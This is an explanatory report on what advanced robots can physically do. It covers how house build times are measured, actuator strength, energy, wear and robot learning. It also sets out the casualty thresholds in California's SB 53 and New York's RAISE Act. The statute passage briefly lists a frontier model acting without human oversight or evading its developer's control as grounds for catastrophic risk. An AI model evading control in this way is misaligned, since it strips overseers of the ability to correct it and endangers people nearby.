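# What advanced robots can physically do: building houses in minutes and causing mass casualties

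## What the two claims mean and how to measure them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a movement, and carries it out with motors or hydraulics. For decades most robots have worked in factories, where they weld, paint and stack. Engineers now also build robots that drive, walk and fly, and control many of them with neural networks, which are programs trained on data rather than given hand-written rules. Two claims about advanced robots are that they could build a house in minutes and that they could kill or injure people on a large scale.

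Neither claim is testable as it stands. "In minutes" can be measured in several ways, and the same building project can take minutes by one measure and months by another. "A large scale" includes no number, although legislators have recently supplied one.

### Three meanings of "a house in minutes"

Lead time is the time it takes to build one house from start to finish. Most people who hear that robots can build houses in minutes probably picture a short lead time, such as bare ground becoming a home in half an hour.

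Time on site is the time spent working on the plot. It can be far shorter than the lead time because a factory can do much of the building beforehand, which is called prefabrication. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Survey of Construction Definitions* separates four methods by how much arrives ready-made. A modular house arrives as finished three-dimensional sections that are joined on a permanent foundation. A panelized house arrives as wall panels and roof trusses, and a precut house as lumber or logs cut to exact size. The fourth method is site-built, but even a site-built house may include factory-made trusses, wall panels and door frames, so the difference between building a house and assembling one is a matter of degree. Record builds, in which large crews race to finish a house, are mostly records for time on site.

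There is a trap in where the clock starts. For the Bureau, construction starts when excavation begins for the footings or foundation. That works for a house that grows out of the ground, but a factory can complete every room of a modular house before anyone digs. A lead time for such a house has to run from whichever comes first, the factory work or the digging. Otherwise it is only time on site under another name. (Boards, cement and pipe that any merchant keeps in stock are fair to take as given. Nobody starts the clock at the felling of the tree.)

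Throughput is the number of houses finished per hour or day. "A house every ten minutes" is a throughput, but it is easy to mistake for a lead time of ten minutes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026) puts completions of single-family houses at an annual rate of 900,000, or about one every 35 seconds. The rate is that high because a very large number of houses are under construction at once. The claim that houses can be built in minutes was therefore true of throughput before robots worked on building sites, and it is a strong claim only when it refers to a single house.

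Little's law connects these quantities. It is a theorem from queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and its author is John Little, an operations researcher at MIT who published a proof in 1961. For houses it reads

$$L = \lambda W$$

where $L$ is the average number of houses under way, $\lambda$ (lambda) is the throughput and $W$ is the average lead time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a proof short enough to follow with a small example. Suppose a builder begins with an empty plot of land and, over 100 days, builds four houses that take 20, 30, 30 and 40 days. Add up the days that each house spent under way and the total is 120 house-days.

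- Averaged over the 100 days, $L = 120/100 = 1.2$ houses under way.
- The throughput is $\lambda = 4/100 = 0.04$ houses per day.
- The average lead time is $W = 120/4 = 30$ days, and $0.04 \times 30 = 1.2$.

$L$ and $W$ are both calculated from the same total of 120, so the equation must balance. Little explains that while an observer can count an item in the system, that item is also adding to its own waiting time. The result holds whatever order the builder takes up the houses in, and even if the pace of work varies. With a suitable way of counting, it also holds when some houses are half-built at the beginning and end of the period.

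A builder who finishes a house every ten minutes, day and night, finishes 144 a day. If each house has a lead time of 30 days, Little's law requires $144 \times 30 = 4{,}320$ houses under way at any moment, each with its own plot, crew and machines. If the lead time is also ten minutes, it requires only one. Output is the same in both cases, but the builder with 4,320 sites needs an enormous number of ordinary machines, while the builder with one site needs machines unlike any in existence and a way around every step slowed by chemistry or legal requirements. More machines on more plots will always increase throughput, but Little's law doesn't settle whether they can also shorten the lead time. Little notes that the equation relates the three quantities but doesn't give a manager a method for improving any of them.

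### What counts as a finished house

A build time can also look short because the clock was stopped early. The U.S. Census Bureau counts a house as complete when all the finished flooring is in (or carpet, if used instead), or when people move in, if that happens first. Flooring is a sensible marker for statisticians because builders tend to install it after the messy work is over, and a surveyor can ask about it in one question. But it is too loose a test for a claim about robots, since a machine could lay a floor in a building with no water supply.

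Under a stricter test, a house counts as built only when all the work is finished. It needs a foundation that carries its weight into the ground; walls, floors and a roof that stand up to wind and snow; weatherproofing (roof covering, windows, doors and seals); wiring and plumbing that are connected and working; and an interior with insulation, wall surfaces, a kitchen and a bathroom. It also has to pass inspection. A machine that puts up bare walls, however quickly, has completed only part of the structure.

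Inspection belongs on the list, even though it is paperwork rather than construction, because nearly every American house goes through an official approval of some kind. Areas that issue no building permits account for less than 1 percent of the U.S. Census Bureau's estimates of construction. The Bureau's definition of a completed house does not include inspection, so an official lead time can end before anyone may lawfully live in the building.

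Build time also depends on the type of dwelling. Manufactured homes, which Americans often call mobile homes, leave the factory on their own chassis and need no permanent foundation. A truck can deliver one in an afternoon. Because they need almost no work on the plot, the U.S. Census Bureau excludes them from its figures on new residential construction, and they are a poor test of the claim. A quoted time is also hard to interpret without the floor area, because a one-room cabin takes much less work than a family house of 200 square metres.

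### Legal thresholds for mass casualties

For the claim about casualties, the most useful numbers come from two American state laws on advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, defines the law's central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to ...", or to property damage above $1 billion. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

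The harm has to arise from a single incident, and the model has to be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

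New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same threshold. Its definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the act's original text, matches California's almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

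An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths meets the threshold, because injuries count as well as deaths. Neither statute's list of definitions includes "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a broken arm is enough. Because the harm must come from a single incident, accidents that kill one person at a time don't count as a catastrophe under this wording, even if they kill thousands in a year.

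The threshold is a legislative choice. It was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and 50 in a later Assembly analysis. Both laws also have a much lower tier, the "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and sooner if it poses an imminent risk to life.

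The statutes are narrower than the claim in other respects. They don't cover a robot that runs on its own small network without a frontier model, whatever it does. Both also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful operations by the American armed forces. It makes sense to borrow only their threshold and count any incident that leaves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, regardless of the machine involved or who was in charge of it. Deaths need a separate count because many accident and war records list the dead far more carefully than the injured.

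### The parts of a robot, and who is in control

Robots that lay bricks and robots that fly have much the same parts. Actuators are the motors, gearing or hydraulic cylinders that move the robot's joints. Sensors, such as cameras and tilt sensors, measure the surroundings and the robot's own position. The controller is the computer that turns those measurements into commands for the actuators. A thermostat is a simple controller that turns a temperature measurement into a command to a boiler. In some newer robots, the controller includes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The hand, or gripper, holds objects. Engineers use the word manipulation for grasping, moving and joining things with it. Power comes from a cable, an engine or a battery, and a robot that has to move about freely can work only as long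 as its battery or fuel lasts.

The weakest of these parts limits how useful a robot is. An arm that can lift an engine block cannot do wiring if its gripper cannot hold a wire.

Robots also differ in how much control a person keeps. In teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance, as a hobbyist flies a toy drone. Other machines handle part of the task, as when adaptive cruise control keeps a car's distance from the one in front while the driver steers. In supervised autonomy, a car steers and brakes for itself, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A person keeps the least control over a machine like a robot vacuum cleaner, which maps and cleans a flat with nobody at home. A dishwasher also runs unattended, but it is automated rather than autonomous because its sequence hardly changes with what is inside.

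Autonomy is separate from physical power. A remote-controlled excavator has no autonomy but can knock down a wall, which a highly autonomous robot vacuum cleaner can't do. Autonomy matters to the building claim mainly because it reduces the labour needed, since a thousand teleoperated robots need about a thousand operators. In the casualty claim, it affects who decided to cause harm. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. An armed drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, however many people it kills.

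### Why a film is not a success rate

Much of what the public knows about new robots comes from short videos that their makers release. A video of a robot hanging a door is good evidence that it did so once but weak evidence that it can do so reliably, because viewers don't know how many failed attempts the makers left out.

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task one time in five. If its makers film ten attempts, the chance that they record at least one success to publish is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. The film may also not reveal that a person was controlling the robot, that the playback was sped up, or that staff placed every object in the room by hand. These omissions are not necessarily dishonest, but people take a demonstration that a robot can do something as evidence of how often it succeeds.

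A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Testers have to define the task and success beforehand, then count every attempt, including those where somebody stepped in to help. They also need a fair number of attempts, because a robot that fails one time in four still has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The result holds only for the conditions tested, so a robot may succeed less often on a muddy building site than in a tidy laboratory.

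Small error rates add up over a long job. If a robot gets each step right 99 times in 100, and cannot notice or repair its own mistakes, it will finish 100 steps in a row without an error only about 37 percent of the time. A house takes far more than 100 steps, so much depends on whether the robot can recover by itself and on its mean time between failures, the average time it works before it stops and needs help or repair. Unreliability slows building, since a wall with one bad joint in ten is a bad wall, but it doesn't protect people in the same way. A heavy machine that malfunctions one time in ten is dangerous because of those malfunctions.

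### The quantities both claims turn on

Both claims depend on what one machine can do, how reliably it does it, how many machines there are, and what the surroundings allow. For building, the first three combine roughly as

$$\text{tasks completed per hour} = n \times r \times p$$

with $n$ machines, each making $r$ attempts per hour at a success rate of $p$. The formula assumes that every machine always has something useful to do, and on a real plot the surroundings decide whether that is so. Only so many machines fit on the plot, and some steps cannot begin until others have ended. The longest chain of such steps is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible lead time however large $n$ becomes.

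There is no comparable formula for the number of people hurt, but that number depends on the same quantities. A machine's strength and speed limit the injury it can do to one person. The number of people injured depends on how many machines act or fail together, how many people are within reach, what barriers separate them from the machines, and how soon somebody can cut the power.

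## Robot bodies: strength, speed, energy and wear

A robot's body limits how many tasks it can attempt in an hour, whatever software it runs. Motors overheat if joints push too hard, loads take time to speed up and slow down, batteries run flat, and parts wear out. For building a house in minutes, energy is the least restrictive of these limits, and the force needed to move quickly is one of the most restrictive.

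### How actuators produce force

In an electric motor, current flows through copper windings inside a magnetic field, and the field pushes on the current and turns the shaft. The turning force, or torque, grows in proportion to the current. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. For a motor with torque $\tau$ (tau) and turning speed $\omega$ (omega), the electrical power it draws is roughly

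$$P = I^2R + \tau\omega$$

where $I$ is the current and $R$ the resistance of the windings. The term $\tau\omega$ is mechanical power and $I^2R$ is heat. Doubling the torque takes twice the current and produces four times the heat. A motor that holds a beam still does no mechanical work, since $\omega$ is zero, but it heats up all the same.

Heat is probably the main reason a humanoid can lift more for a moment than it can all day. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists its humanoid robot's capacity as 50 kg for an instant and 30 kg sustained. If torque rises in proportion to the load, ignoring the weight of the arms, the heavier lift heats the motor windings $(50/30)^2$, or about 2.8, times as fast. Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, objects to peak figures for this reason and proposes that testers measure torque after the joint has warmed up, at the angles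 and speeds of real tasks.

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so engineers put gears between the motor and the joint. A gear ratio of 100 multiplies the torque by nearly 100 and divides the speed by 100. Gearing also adds friction, and Sunbeam points out that the inertia of the motor's spinning parts, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. Such a joint is strong but clumsy in contact, which is a drawback when a robot has to ease a window into its frame. With less gearing, the joint responds better, but the motor has to be bigger and runs hotter. The rest of the limb also has to carry the extra weight, since the elbow supports the wrist's motor and the shoulder supports the motors of both the wrist and the elbow.

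Hydraulic actuators avoid some of this. A pump forces oil into a cylinder, and the piston pushes with a force equal to the pressure times the piston's area. The battery-powered excavator in Volvo Construction Equipment's *EC230 Electric* works at 34.3 megapascals, about 340 times atmospheric pressure, and raises its boom with two cylinders 125 mm across. Each can push with

$$34.3 \times 10^6 \times \frac{\pi}{4} \times 0.125^2 \approx 421{,}000 \text{ newtons}$$

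so the pair could support about 86 tonnes directly. Most of that goes on leverage, since the cylinders push near the hinge and the load hangs far out. Volvo Construction Equipment's *Technical specifications for EC230 Electric* list a lifting capacity of about 5.1 tonnes at a reach of 7.5 m.

The boom's lifting speed depends on the flow of oil. At the pumps' combined maximum of 416 litres a minute, both boom cylinders take about 4.4 seconds to extend fully. Full flow at full pressure would require about 238 kW, but the excavator's motor peaks at 160 kW, so the machine cannot exert its greatest force at its greatest speed. Closed valves hold the boom up without using power. Hydraulics provide a lot of power for their weight, though Sunbeam lists complexity and maintenance as drawbacks.

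### A humanoid, a factory arm and an excavator

Atlas is one of the strongest humanoids on sale, but Boston Dynamics doesn't list its speed or battery capacity. For those figures, this section uses Figure 03, a lighter humanoid from the American company Figure. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives the battery's capacity. The factory arm is the *M-950iA/500*, a six-jointed machine from FANUC, a large Japanese robot maker.

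| Machine | Maker | Mass | Payload | Speed | Power | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | Figure | 61 kg | 20 kg | 1.2 m/s | about 460 W on average (calculated) | 5 h |
| Atlas | Boston Dynamics | 90 kg | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg instant | not listed | not listed | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting |
| M-950iA/500 | FANUC | 2,500 kg | 500 kg | joints turn at 80–170° per second | 5 kW on average | unlimited, on mains power |
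| EC230 Electric | Volvo Construction Equipment | 21.6–26.2 t | about 5.1 t at 7.5 m reach | drives at 1.6 m/s, turns at 69° per second | 110 kW continuous, 160 kW peak | 7–8 h |

The humanoids lift the most relative to their weight, about a third of their mass, compared with about a fifth for the arm and the excavator. A building site also needs absolute strength. Lifting a 500 kg wall panel would take seventeen Atlases at their sustained rating, and they would all have to fit around its edge and move in step. The factory arm can lift the same weight alone and return to a given position to within 0.08 mm, but it is bolted to the floor and reaches only 2.83 m. A humanoid's advantage is that it can walk to the next job, climb stairs and use tools made for people.

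### Strength and size

Scaling up a robot does not easily get around these limits, because its weight grows faster than its strength. If an engineer multiplies every length by $k$, the cross-sections of the robot's limbs, pistons and cables grow by $k^2$, and its strength grows roughly with them. Its volume and weight grow by $k^3$, so its strength relative to weight falls roughly as $1/k$.

As a crude example, suppose that Atlas's joints can just bear its own 90 kg plus a 50 kg load. A copy twice as tall would weigh 720 kg, but its joints could bear only $4 \times 140 = 560$ kg, so it could not stand up. A copy half as tall would weigh about 11 kg and could bear 35 kg, leaving 24 kg for the load, about twice its own weight. Eight of these small copies would weigh as much as one Atlas and could lift 190 kg together. That is an argument for building with many small robots, although each would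 be only 95 cm tall, would carry an eighth of the battery, and could not hold up a ceiling board.

Designers make up for a machine's size by changing its proportions and materials. The small arm in FANUC's *M-710iC/50* (2022) weighs 560 kg and lifts 50 kg, or 9 percent of its weight. The M-950iA/500 lifts 20 percent of its weight, and the arm in ABB's *IRB 8700 Datasheet* weighs about 4,550 kg and lifts 800 kg, or 18 percent. The larger arms are therefore no weaker for their weight, but they are slower. The smallest arm's joints turn at 175–355° per second, the M-950iA/500's at 80–170° and the ABB arm's at 60–115°.

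Scaling explains the direction of that trend. Torque is force times length, so it grows as $k^3$, while an arm's resistance to being swung is mass times length squared, which grows as $k^5$. Angular acceleration therefore falls as $1/k^2$, and an arm twice the size takes about twice as long to swing through the same angle. This makes a single giant machine a poor way to build a house in minutes unless it can finish the job in very few movements.

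### How long a movement takes

Suppose a robot has to move a part a distance $d$, starting and ending at rest, and can speed up or slow down at most at a rate $a$. The quickest way is to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half. Each half takes half the total time $t$, so

$$\frac{d}{2} = \frac{1}{2}a\left(\frac{t}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad t = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}$$

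The square root makes haste expensive. Halving the time takes four times the acceleration.

A robot that accelerates and then brakes a 20 kg part at 1 m/s² moves it 3 m in 3.5 seconds, with a top speed of 1.7 m/s. To do it in half the time, the robot must accelerate the part at 4 m/s² and reach 3.5 m/s. The force on the part rises from 20 to 80 newtons, and since the part also moves twice as fast, the peak power rises eightfold, from about 35 to 277 watts. Four times the torque produces 16 times the heat per second in the motor windings (counting only the torque that accelerates the load), or eight times the heat per movement, since each movement takes half as long. The robot also has to accelerate its own arm, which often weighs more than the part.

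The moving part also carries four times the energy, and whatever it hits has to absorb that energy, so a collision can break the part or hurt a person. Some loads also limit how fast the robot can move them. A full bucket spills and a thin board flexes long before the motors reach their limit.

A top speed $v$ adds another limit over longer distances. Once the robot reaches it, the time becomes

$$t = \frac{d}{v} + \frac{v}{a}$$

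and the first term soon dominates. Figure 03 walks at 1.2 m/s, so it needs at least 25 seconds to carry something 30 m across a plot, however strongly it accelerates. In a ten-minute build it could make about a dozen round trips, with no time left to pick anything up or fix it in place. Builders can shorten the trips by stacking materials next to where they will go, which helps more than faster legs would.

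### Where the energy goes

Raising a mass $m$ by a height $h$ takes an energy of $mgh$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². For 20 kg and 1.5 m, roughly from the floor to a worker's shoulder, that is

$$20 \times 9.8 \times 1.5 = 294 \text{ joules}$$

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a 2 kWh battery holds enough energy for about 24,000 such lifts if nothing goes to waste. The energy needed to raise a house's materials is also no obstacle to building it in minutes. If the materials weigh 100 tonnes and each piece rises 3 m on average, the lifting takes 2.9 million joules, or 0.8 kWh. Over ten minutes, that is about 5 kW, the average draw of the one FANUC arm in the table.

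Robots manage far fewer than 24,000 lifts on a charge. Figure says its Figure 03 robot has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for five hours, which means an average draw of 460 watts. If all of that power went into lifting, the robot would raise 20 kg every 0.64 seconds for five hours. At a more realistic rate of one lift every ten seconds, lifting accounts for 29 watts, or about 6 percent of the total.

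The company gives no breakdown of the rest, but experiments on other humanoids show where it probably goes. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) measured the battery output of a small Chinese humanoid. Standing at rest, the robot drew 135 watts for its legs, computers and joints together. Across about 900 different movements of its left arm, the extra power ranged from −5 watts, when the arm moved to a position that was easier to hold, to 27 watts, about a fifth of the power used at rest.

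Deniz and colleagues tested their model on 46 further movements and attributed only 10.1 percent of the extra power to the mechanical power that moved the arm. They attributed 42.4 percent to heat in the windings, 38.2 percent to friction that grows with speed, and the rest to other friction and interactions between the joints. The arm carried only its own hand, so a working robot would put a larger share into useful lifting, though a heavy load would also heat the windings more.

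Standing uses a lot of energy because a robot's knees are usually bent, and their motors have to keep pushing to stop it from sinking. *X2-N* (2026), on a humanoid that can also roll on wheels, mentions that the bent knees use extra energy even when the wheels do the travelling. Computing also uses power. The design budget in *ToddlerBot* (2025), for a small open-source humanoid, allows 15 watts for the computer and camera and 60 watts for the motors during walking, so the computer and camera use a fifth of the total. In simulation, *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) found human muscles 3.3 times as efficient as robot motors on average over four kinds of movement. That comparison puts the robots at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they had to copy human movements instead of using ones that suit their own joints.

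Heavy lifting cuts Atlas's running time from the normal four hours to two, so its average power must double. The energy gained by the raised loads can explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it is presumably heat from the motors as they hold and steady the weight.

### Charging, wear and breakdowns

Charging reduces the time robots can spend working. Figure quotes a charging power of 2 kW, at which a 2.3 kWh battery needs at least 70 minutes. Atlas can walk to a charging station and swap its own battery in three minutes, and since Boston Dynamics puts a full charge at 1.5 hours, one spare battery is enough to keep it going even during heavy lifting. The excavator's 450 kWh pack takes 1.8 hours on a 250 kW charger. (The brochure also lists a full charge in 80–90 minutes at 150 kW, which is impossible because a pack of that size would take three hours.) Charging time limits how many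 houses the same machines can build in succession, but it doesn't slow a single build that lasts minutes, because every machine can start with a full battery.

Wear is harder to assess, because the companies that know most about it publish little. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the best-documented humanoid deployment, which used the company's previous model, Figure 02. Over 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding and ran for more than 1,250 hours. Once in full use, it worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The forearm, which has to fit three directions of movement into a tight space that is hard to cool, failed most often. For Figure 03, the engineers removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

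Figure describes the hardware failures as minimal but doesn't count them, so outsiders can't calculate a mean time between failures. Assembly Magazine noted that the company also withheld data on how well the robots met its performance targets. Even a perfect record over the 1,250 hours at BMW would have ruled out only a mean much below 420 hours. If failures come at a steady average rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of $M$ hours gets through $T$ hours without one with probability $e^{-T/M}$. For $T = 1{,}250$, that probability falls below 5 percent only when $M$ is less than about 420 hours.

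City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, that load parts in a Chinese factory for wheel bearings. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. It is unclear whether the hours are for each robot or all of them combined. If each 35-to-40-second loading cycle handles one part, 60,000 parts would take about 580 to 670 hours. That suggests the 1,000 hours are the combined total, or less than 100 hours per robot. City News Service reports that the mean time between failures has met the required standard but doesn't say what the standard is.

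Factory arms have a far longer record. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that their makers were claiming a mean time between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. Sickler, who worked for the robotics company Tend.ai, doubted that customers see figures that high. This mean is easily mistaken for a lifespan. If one 30-year-old in a thousand dies each year, the mean time between failures of 30-year-olds is a thousand years, though none of them will live that long. A robot's gears and cables also age, so its failure rate in its early years is a poor guide to the rate in its tenth.

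Quick repairs can make up for frequent failures. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all of Atlas's limbs can be removed and reattached in under five minutes. A robot that broke down every 100 hours and was running again five minutes later would be available 99.9 percent of the time. This assumes that a technician is standing by with the right spare limb and that replacing the limb fixes the fault.

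Breakdowns become routine when many robots are used. If $n$ robots work for $t$ hours, and each runs for a mean of $M$ hours between breakdowns, the expected number of breakdowns is $nt/M$. With a mean of 400 hours, a thousand robots would have 0.4 breakdowns in a ten-minute build and 25 in a ten-hour day. A company could easily build and film one fast house before any robot broke down, but it would need a repair crew to keep building at that speed all day. These figures include only hardware breakdowns, and a robot whose motors all work can still drop a part or misjudge a grip.

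### Running and jumping records of 2026

Humanoid robots have now beaten the human records for the 100 m and the half-marathon. On 26 August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. The same model ran 400 m in 38.15 seconds and cleared 2.88 m in a standing high jump, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). In April 2026, a robot from the electronics company Honor finished a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that the winning robot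 a year earlier took 2 hours 40 minutes, and that only about 40 percent of the robots in the 2026 race ran autonomously.

This is remarkable progress in actuators, balance and cooling, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a robot would work on a building site. A sprinting robot carries nothing, doesn't use its hands and runs on a flat, empty track. Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 m/s, nearly ten times the listed speed of Figure 03. A robot that can speed up and brake at 5 m/s² needs 27 m to reach that speed and stop again, which is more than the width of many plots.

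Stopping is also a problem. In a race the day before the final, the robot that had just set a new record hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the run a significant milestone but says the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and keep working. In the bearing factory, the Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

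Some of the racing hardware may still be used in working robots. Honor's half-marathon winner had a liquid cooling system that the company designed itself, and Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told reporters that the cooling and the sturdier structure could serve in industry, according to C5N's *Un robot batió el récord mundial humano de media maratón*. Better cooling would let a motor hold a high torque for longer, which a robot needs to carry heavy loads all day.

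## How robots control their hands, and how often they succeed

A robot that builds something has to grip, turn and join parts, so small errors matter much more than they do in walking or running. Rivière and Denain (2026) note that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Their review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots were already in commercial use for delivery, inspection and warehouse transport, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects were still in the laboratory.

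Ordinary factory arms avoid the problem because engineers fix the position of every part and program the arm to repeat one path. This method fails when a part is out of place. A robot on a building site would have to find each part, decide how to hold it and correct its grip. The leading approach to these tasks is the vision-language-action model.

### From camera image to movement

These models work in a loop, which Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, describe as follows.

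1. The robot's cameras take images. The written instruction, such as "fold the towel", stays the same for the whole task.
2. A vision-language model, the kind of network that can answer questions about a photograph, turns the images and the instruction into a long list of numbers. These encode what is in the scene and how it bears on the task.
3. A second network turns those numbers into an action chunk, a sequence of 10 to 50 future movements for the joints and the gripper.
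4. The robot carries out the movements in order.
5. The cameras take new images, and the loop begins again.

The second network usually starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps. One common way of doing this is flow matching. Let $A$ be the chunk of movements that a human demonstrator made and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) a chunk of random numbers of the same size. In training, as Pan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *World-to-Wrist*, set it out, the computer mixes the two:

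$$X_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

As $\tau$ grows from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the demonstrated movement at the constant rate $A - \varepsilon$. Engineers train the network to predict that rate from the mixture, $\tau$ and the information about the scene. When the robot is working, $A$ is unknown, so the network starts from noise and takes small steps in the direction it predicts.

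For example, flow matching can set how wide the gripper opens. If the random start is 9 cm and the right opening is 3 cm, the rate is −6 cm, and ten steps, each a tenth of that, bring the opening down to 3 cm. This method helps when there are several right answers. If half the demonstrators reached around the left of a cup and half around the right, a network trained to output the average movement would send the hand into the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left and others to the right.

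Chunks reduce computation but delay reactions. Adamopoulos and colleagues give the example of π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, which computes a new chunk every half second, taking at most a tenth of a second each time. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm between chunks. If a screw slips in the meantime, the hand keeps following a plan based on old images. Figure's *Helix* describes a way to react faster, in which a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction while a fast one sends new movements 200 times a second.

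If the computer responds late, the robot can jerk or stop. Powerful processors are heavy and drain the battery, so some engineers put them in a nearby server and send images to it wirelessly. Adamopoulos and colleagues tested a server with four processors, which ran eight different models for up to 64 robots and responded on time in 98 percent of cases. At that rate, a thousand robots on a building site would need about 16 such servers, which seems affordable compared with the cost of the robots.

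A camera on a robot's head shows the whole scene, but the robot's hand often blocks the view of the place where two parts meet. Many robots therefore have cameras on their wrists too. Pan and colleagues trained their model to predict what the wrist camera would show next, because a task like inserting a plug depends on small changes at the fingertips.

### Where the training data comes from

The most direct source of data is teleoperation. A person steers the robot's arms through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and the network learns to reproduce the movements. The recordings fit the robot's body exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and a robot's.

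A robot trained by copying skilled operators may also struggle to recover from its mistakes, which matters in long tasks. The operators seldom make those mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. A small error can move the hand into a position that never occurs in the data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company keeps failed and slow attempts in the training data for its π0.7 model and labels them as such, so that the model can learn from them without treating them as examples to copy.

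People can also record demonstrations without a robot. *RDT2* describes a model trained on over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded in many different places with a portable hand-held device. Video of people's ordinary movements is even cheaper to collect. Figure gathers it through a phone app and worn cameras for a dataset called Index. According to company figures reported in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, more than 86,000 people take part each week, and the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of video every second.

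That comes to about 50,000 hours of video a day, or some four hours per participant per week, which is plausible. City News Service estimates that the world has about 500,000 hours of usable recordings from real robots, and that a general model would need tens of millions. Index would collect 500,000 hours of video in ten days. An hour of video is less useful than an hour of robot data, though, because it doesn't record how hard a person pressed and it shows a hand with different joints from the robot's, so engineers have to compensate for these differences. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its robot learned to walk through cluttered homes from human video alone, but walking is easier to transfer to a robot than hand tasks such as tightening a nut.

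Robots can practise in simulation around the clock without breaking anything. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the computer scores each attempt and adjusts the network towards whatever scored well. This has worked especially well for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller that the company trained this way, along with over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Contact with objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on details like friction, oil and how cloth bunches up.

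Real robots can also practise by reinforcement learning, but this is slower and causes some breakage. Most developers combine the methods. They pretrain a general model on a large mixture of data, then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of data for one task. According to Rivière and Denain, the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The general model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

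### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published one of the more informative tests of a humanoid's hands. The company tested its Figure 03 robot, running a new model called Helix 2.5, in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed.

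Figure wanted to know how much the human-behaviour data helped, so it tested two versions of the model. Both had the same architecture and the same fine-tuning data for the three chores, but only one had been through pretraining on Index. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

| Task | With Index pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
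| Tidying away the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |
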